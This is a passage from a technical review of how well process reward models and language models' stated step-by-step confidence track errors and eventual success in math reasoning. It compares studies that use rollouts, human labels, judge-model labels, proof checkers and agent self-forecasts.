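Most of the material for a direct comparison already exists. Ding and colleagues ran eight rollouts per step on all of *ProcessBench*, so those solutions have both human and rollout-based labels and lack only the confidences. Park and colleagues have released partial solutions with estimated success rates, but these would still need human labels. Asking several models for their confidence in the *ProcessBench* steps would cost little compared with the labels.

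## Process reward models tested against rollouts and against human labels

Two studies test the step scores of process reward models as probabilities, and both include Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Park and colleagues compare its scores with rollout success rates and find the scores much too high. Agnihotri and Kapoor compare its scores with the human labels in *ProcessBench* and report an ECE of only 0.012, but they first used some of those labels to correct the scores. The two studies use different solutions, but no other published work comes as close to testing the same scores against both rollouts and human labels.

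### Scores against success rates

Park and colleagues used six completers with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each completer wrote eight solutions to each question. The researchers cut every solution after each step and had the same completer write eight rollouts from each cut, so a question with ten-step solutions took 640 rollouts per completer. They then compared the fraction of successful rollouts with the reward model's score for the same partial solution. They tested the scores on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

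To correct the scores, they collected rollouts for 500 problems from the MATH training set and fine-tuned the reward model with quantile regression. The corrected model gives three numbers instead of one, which estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. For quantile $\beta$, an estimate $\hat r$ and a soft label $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ \hat r-\tilde p).$$

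At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This pushes the estimate down until the true rate is above it about 90% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, the loss penalizes both equally, so the estimate is the median.

The table shows the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after the correction, using the median, and the share of problems that each completer solves in a single attempt.

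| Completer | MATH500 solved | MATH500 ECE, before | MATH500 ECE, after | AIME solved | AIME ECE, before | AIME ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
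| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Overestimation accounts for over 70% of the squared error with every completer on MATH500 and over 96% on AIME. The correction helps in every row. The near-perfect 0.004 is less impressive than it looks because Llama-3.2-1B almost never solves an AIME problem, so a constant score of zero would do about as well.

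Park and colleagues say in their conference abstract that the scores are too high particularly when smaller models complete the solution. This is true on MATH500, but on AIME the ECE is lowest for the weakest model and highest for the one that solves the most problems. This is probably because a 1-billion-parameter model's steps on AIME problems are often visibly wrong, so the reward model scores them low, whereas a stronger model writes many sound steps on problems it still can't finish. If ECE is instead calculated with equal weight for every bin, the weakest model has the highest error on AIME, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

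The exact sizes of these errors are uncertain. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) recomputed them from the data that Park and colleagues released and got much higher values. For the same reward model and completers, they report an uncorrected ECE of 0.17 to 0.44 on MATH500 and 0.56 to 0.77 on AIME. Different bins can't explain the increase, because the Brier scores, which don't depend on bins, are also much higher. For MATH500, they used the problems collected for the correction rather than the test problems, but that wouldn't explain the increase on AIME. The pattern across completers is more reliable than the numbers, because both papers put the six completers in the same order on MATH500 and find the largest AIME errors with the two R1 models.

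### Scores against human labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor mainly want a reward for training other models. Their scorer, FxAI-DM, is a language model of about 26 billion parameters with an added output layer that gives probabilities for a fixed list of options. For each step in *ProcessBench*, they show it the solution up to that step and ask whether the step is correct. They ask once with the options in each order and average the two probabilities to cancel any bias toward the option listed first.

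They correct the resulting probability $p$ with two fitted parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$r = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(p) + b\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse. Changing $b$ raises or lowers all the probabilities, and changing $a$ spreads them out or pulls them together. With the values that the paper fitted for judging final answers, $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, a probability of 95% becomes 92% and one of 50% becomes 36%.

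The test uses all 16,548 labelled steps in *ProcessBench*. Agnihotri and Kapoor split the solutions in half at random 20 times, fitted the correction on 100 solutions from one half and measured the results on the other. The "100 labels" in their results are therefore 100 labelled solutions, or nearly 500 labelled steps. They compared FxAI-DM with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and with a judge model. The judge is built on the same underlying language model, and its confidence comes from its ordinary token probabilities.

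| Scorer | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, corrected | Brier, raw | Brier, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | not reported | 0.012 | not reported | 0.051 |
| FxAI-DM | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.041 |

The corrected ECEs are almost identical, and a constant prediction could match them, so they are of little use for choosing the best scorer. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore rely on the Brier score. If the labelled steps are those up to and including each first error, 13.4% of them are wrong, and a constant prediction of 86.6% would have a Brier score of 0.116. All three corrected scorers do far better than that, but the raw judge does slightly worse, even though it ranks steps well.

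The comparison favours FxAI-DM in size, as it has more than three times as many parameters as the reward model. But the Qwen team trained its reward model specifically to judge steps, while FxAI-DM had no training on step labels.

### How much of the overconfidence is a fault

A reward model that judged validity perfectly would still look overconfident in Park and colleagues' test, as the constructed example in the previous section did. Their results contain a clear instance. One of their experiments uses the reward model's score for the bare question, before the completer has written anything, to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

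$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. They set $C = 0.99$, so a single attempt is enough only if $p$ is at least 0.99. With the raw scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the average was 1.04 attempts on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. At least 96% of the MATH500 questions and 75% of the AIME questions must therefore have had scores of 0.99 or more.

A score of 0.99 for a bare question is far too high as a forecast for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves 0.4% of the AIME problems, but it is reasonable as a judgement of validity, because a solution with no steps has no wrong steps. However, the reward model was trained on scores at the ends of steps, so its output for a bare question may not mean much in either sense.

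Agnihotri and Kapoor's restart experiment shows a similar gap after real steps. FxAI-DM marked the first error in 800 failed attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter model at problems it rarely solved. The small model succeeded 13.3% of the time when restarted just before the marked step and 6.9% when restarted just after it. Restarting before or after a randomly chosen step gave about the same success rate. If the marks are right, every step before them is valid, and a perfect validity score for those partial solutions would be about 87 percentage points above the success rate. Some marks are surely wrong, but the success rate is so low that moderate labeling errors wouldn't close the gap.

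Comparing reward models by their training data provides another test. Park and colleagues also examined Math-Shepherd's reward model and ReasonEval-7B, the reward model from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024).

| Reward model | Training labels | What a high score should mean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Hard rollout labels that a judge model confirmed | The step is valid |
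| ReasonEval-7B | Human labels from PRM800K | The step is valid |
| Math-Shepherd | Hard rollout labels | At least one of eight rollouts would succeed |

Park and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd's model behaves much like the Qwen model, and that ReasonEval-7B is already fairly well calibrated. This suggests that a mismatch between validity and success doesn't explain all the overconfidence. If it did, Math-Shepherd's model should be the best calibrated of the three, because only its labels come from rollouts alone. Ma and colleagues' figures are partly consistent with Park and colleagues' findings. On MATH500, the uncorrected ECE of ReasonEval-7B is lower than the Qwen model's with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the completer (0.098 against 0.171), but higher with Llama-3.2-1B (0.480 against 0.440).

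This doesn't refute the explanation, because none of the three models learned to predict a success rate. A model that perfectly learned hard labels from eight rollouts would output 0.94 when the success rate is 0.3. Math-Shepherd's model should therefore score steps far above their success rate, even when that rate is measured with the completer that produced its labels.

ReasonEval-7B's low error may also come from giving low scores to many good solutions, which can make a model less overconfident on average even if it is poor at telling good solutions from bad ones. When Park and colleagues used ReasonEval-7B to pick the best of 64 solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the chosen solutions were right 53.0% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a single random attempt.

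A cleaner test needs a reward model trained on success rates themselves. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* trained a standard reward model on these soft labels for problems with images, then compared its scores with the success rates in held-out data. The errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problems with rollouts from the same source as the training labels. They were much larger on a set of geometry problems left out of training.

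The same kind of model was then tested on four new benchmarks, with 16 rollouts per step. Its ECE ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, and overestimation made up 93% of its average squared error. The completer may have differed from the one used to produce the training labels, which could explain part of this error. But the scores were meant to predict success, so the error can't come from confusing success with validity, and some of the overconfidence on unfamiliar problems is a real fault.

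Validity scores are also flawed on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B finds the exact first error in 68.0% of the faulty MATH solutions in *ProcessBench*, but in only 55.2% of those from Omni-MATH. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that FxAI-DM's verdicts on final answers were overconfident when the small model practised only on hard problems. The average probability was 28%, but 17% of the answers were right. Whether a final answer is right doesn't depend on which model might have continued the solution, so the choice of label can't explain the 11-point gap.

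The gap that Park and colleagues report therefore has at least two causes, and we can't tell from the published figures exactly how much each contributes. The extreme scores for bare questions come mostly from judging a validity score as if it were an estimate of success rate. On AIME steps, where the reward model probably also misses many errors, both causes are likely to be large. The raw ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on *ProcessBench* would help to separate them, but Agnihotri and Kapoor give only the corrected value.

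### Why one score can't be calibrated for every completer

Bare questions also show why calibration to success depends on the completer. The reward model gives each MATH500 question the same score for all six completers, because its input is the same. But Llama-3.2-1B solves 22.6% of the questions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 79.9%. Calibrated scores must average to the completer's success rate, so no set of scores can be calibrated for both. Scores averaging 51% would be off by about 29 points for each, too high for Llama and too low for Qwen.

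Later steps contain some clues about which model wrote them, since a weak model's mistakes show up in the text. A reward model could use these clues to lower its forecast. But the problem returns when two completers continue the same partial solution, because the score can't change with the completer. Validity doesn't have this problem, because a step such as 12 × 5 = 50 is false whichever model continues from it.

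On their project page, Park and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to this mismatch. They argue that a reward model trained on a 72-billion-parameter model's reasoning will overestimate how well a 1-billion-parameter model will do. The experiment with image problems supports this explanation, since scores were too high when a 2-billion-parameter model generated the rollouts, even on familiar kinds of problems.

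But the mismatch can't fully explain the Qwen reward model's calibration error. Zhang and colleagues labeled its training data using the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, and the smaller version is also one of Park and colleagues' completers. With that completer, the ECE on MATH500 is 0.098, the lowest of the six, but the ECE on AIME is 0.355.

Park and colleagues deal with the mismatch by collecting rollouts from the completer they plan to use, so each new completer needs new rollouts. Every completer gets the same number of attempts under the raw scores, but under the corrected scores Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets 15 of the 64 possible attempts on MATH500 and Llama-3.2-1B gets 41.

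*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* avoids that drawback by having several output layers score each step and giving more weight to the lower scores. This cuts the average ECE on the four image benchmarks from 0.257 to 0.186. The method favors low scores regardless of which completer will continue, so it should help with weak completers but could make the scores too low for strong ones.

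### The case for success rates

Park and colleagues have a good defense of their choice of standard, because a program that allocates computing time needs an estimate of how likely the completer is to succeed. Their formula gives two attempts when the chance of success per attempt is 90%, and 21 when it is 20%. Knowing that every step so far is valid doesn't distinguish these cases.

Using raw scores to set the number of attempts greatly reduces accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B solves 47.6% of MATH500 when the reward model picks the best of 64 solutions. When raw scores set the number of attempts, it makes about one attempt per question and solves 22.8%. With corrected scores, it solves 46.2% using 64% of the full number of attempts. On AIME, corrected scores reduce the number of attempts by less than 10% with every completer.

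The researchers used the corrected scores only to set the number of attempts and kept the raw scores for picking the best solution. This fits what the reward model learned. The raw scores are "overconfident" here only in the sense that they overestimate the chance of success, and they may still be good judgements of validity.

Park and colleagues also suggest going back when the success rate is low. That is less convincing, because a low rate alone doesn't show that there is anything to fix. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's restarts, the small model had a 13.3% chance of success before the marked error. If all the steps before it were valid, going back further would be pointless, and a stronger completer would help more. The useful signals for going back are the fall to 6.9% and a direct judgement that the step is wrong.

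### What else differs between the studies

Even if the two studies used the same kind of labels, their ECEs wouldn't be comparable, because they were measured on different sets of solutions. Park and colleagues' completers wrote their own solutions to MATH500 and AIME problems. The *ProcessBench* solutions come from twelve models, only some of which are among those completers, and some of the solutions are to much easier problems. *ProcessBench* also balances right and wrong final answers, whereas between 86% and almost 100% of attempts on AIME fail, depending on the completer. *ProcessBench* leaves out solutions on which the experts couldn't agree.

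The studies also score different parts of a solution. *ProcessBench* has no labels after the first error, but Park and colleagues run rollouts from every step. Most AIME solutions fail, so many of their steps must come after a mistake. Zhang and colleagues removed such steps from the training data, so Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B wasn't trained to score them. If it gives a high score to a correct calculation that follows a fatal error, the score counts as overconfident in Park and colleagues' test and isn't included in Agnihotri and Kapoor's.

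The tests of these corrections differ in difficulty. Park and colleagues found that simple methods, which rescale all scores by one rule, work poorly on AIME after fitting on MATH. Agnihotri and Kapoor found two parameters enough, but they fitted and tested them on steps from the same collection. When they fitted their final-answer correction on problems of mixed difficulty and then used it on hard ones, the 11-point gap described above remained. So validity may be no easier to calibrate than success when the problems change.

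## Models' stated confidence in their own steps, checked by a judge model

Researchers can test a process reward model on solutions that people have already labelled, but testing a model's confidence in its own steps requires new solutions and new labels.

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers who need labels for thousands of solutions use a judge model instead. Theron used one in October 2026 for what is probably the most direct test so far of whether a model's stated confidence falls when it makes a mistake.

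### How Theron labelled the steps

Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each problem. The problems came from GSM8K and the middle difficulty levels of MATH. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step, then its confidence that every step so far was correct (the on-track figure). Theron discarded the 7% to 17% of each model's solutions that broke the required format, then kept only problems of middling difficulty for each model, which left 3,873 solutions.

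Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each solution. Its prompt included the problem, a reference solution, the right answer and the numbered steps, but not the confidences, which might have influenced its verdict. The instructions were to accept valid methods that differ from the reference and steps that reason correctly from an earlier wrong result.

Theron first tried the judge on 200 *ProcessBench* solutions from GSM8K and MATH. It located the error exactly in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and to within one step in 94. It correctly found no error in 97 of 100 error-free solutions. These results give a *ProcessBench* F1 score of 90.6. The Qwen team's judge scored 61.2, but that figure also covers Olympiad-level problems.

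In a second check, Theron labelled 30 of the new solutions by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and chose the same step as the judge in 28. With so few solutions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. All 30 came from Qwen or Llama and had wrong final answers, so this check doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on solutions with right answers. It does avoid one problem with the first check, which is that Claude may have seen the *ProcessBench* labels in training, as they have been public since 2024.

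### Confidence at the first error

The AUROC in the table is for the on-track figure, compared only between steps with the same number.

| Model | Solutions with an error | Step confidence at first error | On-track confidence at first error | Mean on-track confidence, clean solutions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 of 1,164 | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 of 1,314 | 97.6% | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.561 |
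| Mistral-7B | 761 of 1,197 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 66 of 163 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.500 |

High confidence at the first error doesn't prove bad calibration, because even a calibrated model is sometimes confident in a wrong step. The on-track figure is more revealing because, at the last step, a calibrated model's figure would on average equal its share of solutions without an error, which is 58% for Qwen, 47% for Llama, 36% for Mistral and 60% for Phi-4. Theron doesn't report ECE, but found that confidence stayed between 95% and 100% around the error. If it stays there through the last step, the models are overconfident by roughly 37 to 63 points.

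Llama's on-track confidence gives a faint signal of error. It fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first errors, compared with 4.1% of same-numbered steps in clean solutions to the same problems. A program that backtracked at every such fall would still miss more than 90% of these errors. In the other three models, falls of this size occurred at no more than 1.6% of first errors.

The two stated figures can also be compared with each other without labels. By the chain rule, the on-track figure should equal the product of the step confidences so far, if each of these assumes that the earlier steps are valid. Qwen's on-track figure at the first error was 9.2 points above this product on average. The figures could still be consistent, because the prompt asks about the step "taken on its own", which a model could read as the step's overall chance of being correct. The on-track figure would then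 only have to be no higher than the lowest step confidence. But the average difference between the two figures at the first error was under half a point in every model, so the models were probably writing the same number twice.

Theron's labels suit the on-track figure better than the step confidence. They mark the first wrong step and every step after it as wrong, even though a later step that reasons correctly from a wrong result is acceptable under the judge's instructions. High confidence in such a step is appropriate, so the step-confidence AUROC, between 0.500 and 0.552, slightly understates how well the models' confidence separates correct steps from wrong ones.

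Of the 2,017 solutions in which the judge flagged an error, 231 still reached the right answer. Labels copied from the final answer would have marked every step in these solutions correct. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of error-free solutions, as it did on *ProcessBench*, about 56 of the 231 contain no error. The hand check can't test this estimate because it covered only solutions with wrong answers. Leaving out all 231 makes little difference to the main result, as the AUROC stays at or below 0.56.

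### Whether judge errors could hide a signal

Wrong labels pull AUROC towards 0.5, so a poor judge could make useful confidence scores look uninformative. By the attenuation formula, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as Llama's 0.561 only if $\alpha + \beta$ were about 0.8. Here $\alpha$ is the share of wrong steps among those labelled correct, and $\beta$ is the share of correct steps among those labelled wrong.

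The judge's errors are much too rare for that. Suppose the judge labels 100 faulty and 100 clean solutions of six steps each, and the first error in a faulty solution is always at step 4. At the error rates from *ProcessBench*, the judge would place the error one step off in nine faulty solutions, which mislabels one step in each. It would misplace the error by more, or miss it, in another six, which mislabels at most three steps in each. It would also flag an error in three clean solutions, which mislabels at most six steps in each. That makes at most 45 wrong labels among 1,200 steps, and $\alpha + \beta$ can't exceed 0.13. Llama's true AUROC would then be at most 0.57.

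This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the model's confidence. They may be related, since both could miss the same plausible mistake, but that would make the model look better than it is. A more worrying possibility is that the judge marks the error one step late, after the model's confidence has dipped and recovered. Theron checked for this by comparing on-track confidence just before, at and just after the marked step. Llama's averages were 97.9%, 97.2% and 97.2%, and the other models' averages moved by 0.3 points or less. Phi-4 writes 100% so often that nearly every comparison between two steps is a tie, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5 under any labels.

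The written percentages therefore carry almost no information about errors, but the models might still have information about their errors that they don't report. Theron doesn't establish whether the models can't recognise their mistakes, are too committed to what they have just written, or register doubt internally without expressing it in the percentage. Showing each model its own partial solution in a new prompt would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't test this.

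Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, provide some evidence for unexpressed doubt in the same Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. They made tiny changes to the vectors that represent the text and measured how much the probability of each written token changed. In MATH solutions known to contain an error, the most sensitive 10% of sentences included the first wrong one in 34% to 45% of cases, compared with 16% to 21% when sentences were ranked by their least probable token and roughly 10% for a random choice. The models weren't stating confidences in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the same signal was present in Theron's solutions.

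### What selection and exclusion change

Keeping only problems of middling difficulty affects AUROC as well as the calibration gap. If a model is more confident on problems it almost always solves than on those it almost never solves, AUROC over all problems would be higher. So the near-chance result shows that stated confidence is little help in finding errors on problems the model sometimes gets right, but it might still help to tell easy problems from ones the model almost never solves. The result for Phi-4 is based on only 25 problems.

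The 35 excluded solutions have less effect. The judge found no error in 32 of them, just under 2% of the solutions with wrong answers, and named a step that didn't exist in the other three. The judge missed so few errors partly because it had the right answer, which showed that each of these solutions contained an error.

Leaving these solutions out makes the models look slightly more accurate. Counting Phi-4's seven omitted solutions as faulty would lower its share of clean solutions from 60% to 57%. Its AUROC would barely change because its confidence barely varies.

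### Training a model to state step confidence

Training can make the numbers more informative. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, that reasons privately and then writes out a solution with a confidence for each step. They had no step labels for training, so they combined the step confidences into a single number $p$ for the whole solution. The reward was

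$$R = 2py - p^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. This equals $y - (p-y)^2$, so the model gains a point for a right answer and loses its Brier score. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $p = q$.

They tried two ways of computing $p$. The first multiplies the step confidences, so ten steps at 80% give 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution even though no single step looks doubtful. The second takes the lowest step confidence, which forces the model to single out at least one step but also introduces a bias. If two steps each have an independent 90% chance of being valid, and the answer is right only when both are, the reward pushes the lower confidence down to 81%.

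The test used BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest AIME problems, and GPT-5 was the judge. The smoothed ECE in the table averages over nearby confidences instead of using bins. The last column gives the Brier score a model would get if it always stated its own average accuracy.

| Model | Steps judged correct | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Brier score | Constant prediction |
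|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-4B, product | 49.7% | 0.741 | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-4B, minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.258 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.601 | 0.210 | 0.211 | 0.177 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.9% | 0.676 | 0.294 | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-max | 88.9% | 0.717 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

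Training clearly helps, and the minimum works better than the product. But no model beats a constant prediction, and only the version trained on the minimum comes very close. Gemini and Qwen3-max have low Brier scores mostly because they are accurate. If Gemini had written 100% after every step, its Brier score would have been 0.109. Wu and colleagues also point out that the larger models' accuracy hardly varies with their stated confidence.

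The labels are less trustworthy than Theron's. GPT-5's input included the model's confidence in each step and its justification for that confidence, so GPT-5's verdicts may lean towards the model's own assessment. The input also included whether the final answer was right, which could favour the trained models in particular, because they were trained to predict that. Wu and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

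The AUROC also pools steps from every solution. The version trained on the minimum separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.863, so it could score well above 0.5 on steps by giving every step in a solution the same number, even if it couldn't identify the wrong step. Theron's choice of problems limits this effect. The timing also differs, because Wu and colleagues' model finishes its private reasoning before it states any confidence. Its higher AUROC is therefore compatible with Theron's finding.

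Wu and colleagues also examined a network, trained alongside the model, that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Its estimate dropped when the reasoning reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused the contradiction, so the estimate is a poor guide to whether a step is valid.

### Human checks of GPT labels

Wen and colleagues had a human inspector check their judge, GPT-5.6, which marked the first wrong sentence in each solution. The inspector agreed with its choice in 169 of 180 faulty solutions (93.9%), with 82 of 90 in mathematics and 87 of 90 in logic. The inspector also confirmed 29 of 30 solutions in which GPT-5.6 had found no error, and considered the other one ambiguous. In a related task, where the models rewrote single sentences and GPT-5.6 judged the new versions, the inspector agreed with GPT-5.6 in 78 of 80 cases (97.5%).

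The inspector read GPT-5.6's choice first and then looked for earlier mistakes. This is a reasonable way to catch bad labels, but it probably overstates agreement on the exact location, since annotators who work separately often choose different steps, as in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot. Theron's blind check is smaller, but its result of 28 out of 30 is stronger evidence than the same rate from an inspector who had seen the judge's answer.

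Wen and colleagues use these labels only to test how well their scores rank the sentences within a solution. They warn that the scores aren't probabilities of error and may not be comparable between questions, so the study doesn't measure calibration.

### Labels from proof checkers

A proof checker can label steps without relying on anyone's opinion. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two such programs, Z3 and Isabelle, to label 40,000 steps for training process reward models. Suppose a step concludes B from A and "A implies B". Z3 adds "not B" to the premises and checks whether all three statements can be true together. They can't, so the step is valid. If the step instead concluded C from B and "A implies B", the premises could be true and C false, so Z3 would reject it.

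Isabelle normally stops at the first error in a proof. To get a label for every step, Kamoi and colleagues ran it once per step and replaced the proofs of all the other steps with "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof. Each step is therefore labeled on the assumption that the other steps are correct. These labels are suitable for checking a model's confidence in a single step, but checking the on-track figure would need a separate rule that marks every step after the first error as wrong.

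The main limitation is that the model must write its solutions in formal syntax. Kamoi and colleagues discarded solutions with invalid syntax and left out logic problems whose solutions use temporary assumptions, as proofs by contradiction do. Their mathematics problems are only at the level of GSM8K. A model's confidence in formal solutions may also differ from its confidence in solutions written in ordinary prose, since it could be sure of the mathematics but unsure of the syntax.

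A step can also be labeled correct when it is valid in the formal proof but wrong for the original problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model translated the word problems for Isabelle. In one published example, the translation adds 2010 − 2022 + 2005 years to a man's age, and the step that uses this expression counts as correct because it follows from the premises. Isabelle also rejects true statements when the proof method named in the step is too weak to prove them.

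Despite these limits, the labels carry over to ordinary text. Training on them raised the AUROC of a Llama-based process reward model on *ProcessBench* steps from 0.674 to 0.773. It may also make a model too strict. After training, the model's score for a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44 fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

### Frontier models

No published study appears to compare the leading models of late 2026 with step labels in this way. The closest results are Wu and colleagues' figures for two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests newer models, but only on whole answers. Its Brier scores range from 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so newer models are not always well calibrated. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) includes four reasoning models and also evaluates whole answers.

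*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines single steps, but it compares how decisive the wording is with an estimate of the model's internal confidence. A model that was wrong at every step would still get a perfect score if its wording matched that estimate.

Judge labels are also harder to trust for these models. Theron's judge was far stronger than the models it checked, and it had reference solutions to fairly easy problems. Pandit and colleagues tested judges on Olympiad-level solutions they collected from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was the best judge. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on correct and incorrect steps) was 86.5%, but only 70.6% when it had to find the first error.

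Weaker judges accepted most steps. The scores reported for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that it accepted about 97% of correct steps and 56% of incorrect ones. In this data set, 58% of the steps are correct, but Claude would label about 80% of them correct. Judged by Claude's labels, a model that gave every step 80% confidence would look calibrated, even though it was overconfident by 22 points.

Using a model to judge its own steps may add to the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models'. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's bias towards its own solutions may not fully explain these results.

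How researchers question the judge also affects its accuracy. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first rejected step as the first error, GPT-5's balanced accuracy in finding the first error rose from 70.6% to 76.7%, and Gemini's from 52.5% to 66.1%. Theron asked for the first error directly, which worked well on easier problems but may not be best for harder ones.

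## Step confidence scored by the final outcome

Researchers can avoid judging individual steps by labeling every step with the outcome of the whole attempt. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels. A model trained on outcome labels learns to estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) calls this estimate the value of a partial solution.

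### An agent's forecast of its own success

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP rejects step correctness as ill-defined in long tasks and asks the confidence $c_t$ at step $t$ to track eventual success instead:

$$c_t \approx \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails.

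The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that allows up to 30 steps per attempt. Before any training, the agent succeeded in 20.1% of attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last much longer. If every failed attempt used all 30 steps, successful attempts would average about seven.

A step's label can therefore be predicted fairly well from its step number. Ranking earlier steps as more likely to succeed gave an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's stated confidence. A high AUROC can also come from recognising easy tasks. Hathidara restricts which steps are compared to separate these effects from foresight, the ability to tell a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. The last column of the table covers four versions of the agent, all trained with a reward based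 on the Brier score against the outcome.

| Comparison | What can raise the AUROC | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | Task difficulty, step number, foresight | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 |
| First three steps | Task difficulty, foresight | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Mean confidence per task, first three steps | Task difficulty | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | Foresight | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
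| Attempts at the same task, same step number | Foresight | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The trained agents' confidence predicts earlier which tasks they will fail. In a small test, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks when it always chose its most likely output, whereas the trained agents' first-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. But none of the changes in the last two rows is distinguishable from zero, and they are based on few tasks, because most tasks had only successes or only failures. The confidence could help a system decide which tasks to hand to a person, but there is no good evidence that training made the confidence a better indicator of when an attempt has gone wrong.

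In TextWorld, a second text-based environment, foresight over the first three steps did improve slightly, but a control agent rewarded only for success and correct formatting did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.517 compared with 0.506.

Training on ALFWorld also reduced the ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning how rare success is, since its mean confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Across the experiments, 4.6% to 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always gave that share as its confidence would get a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. Over the first three steps, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the roughly 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant prediction.

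### Whether experts can label an agent's steps

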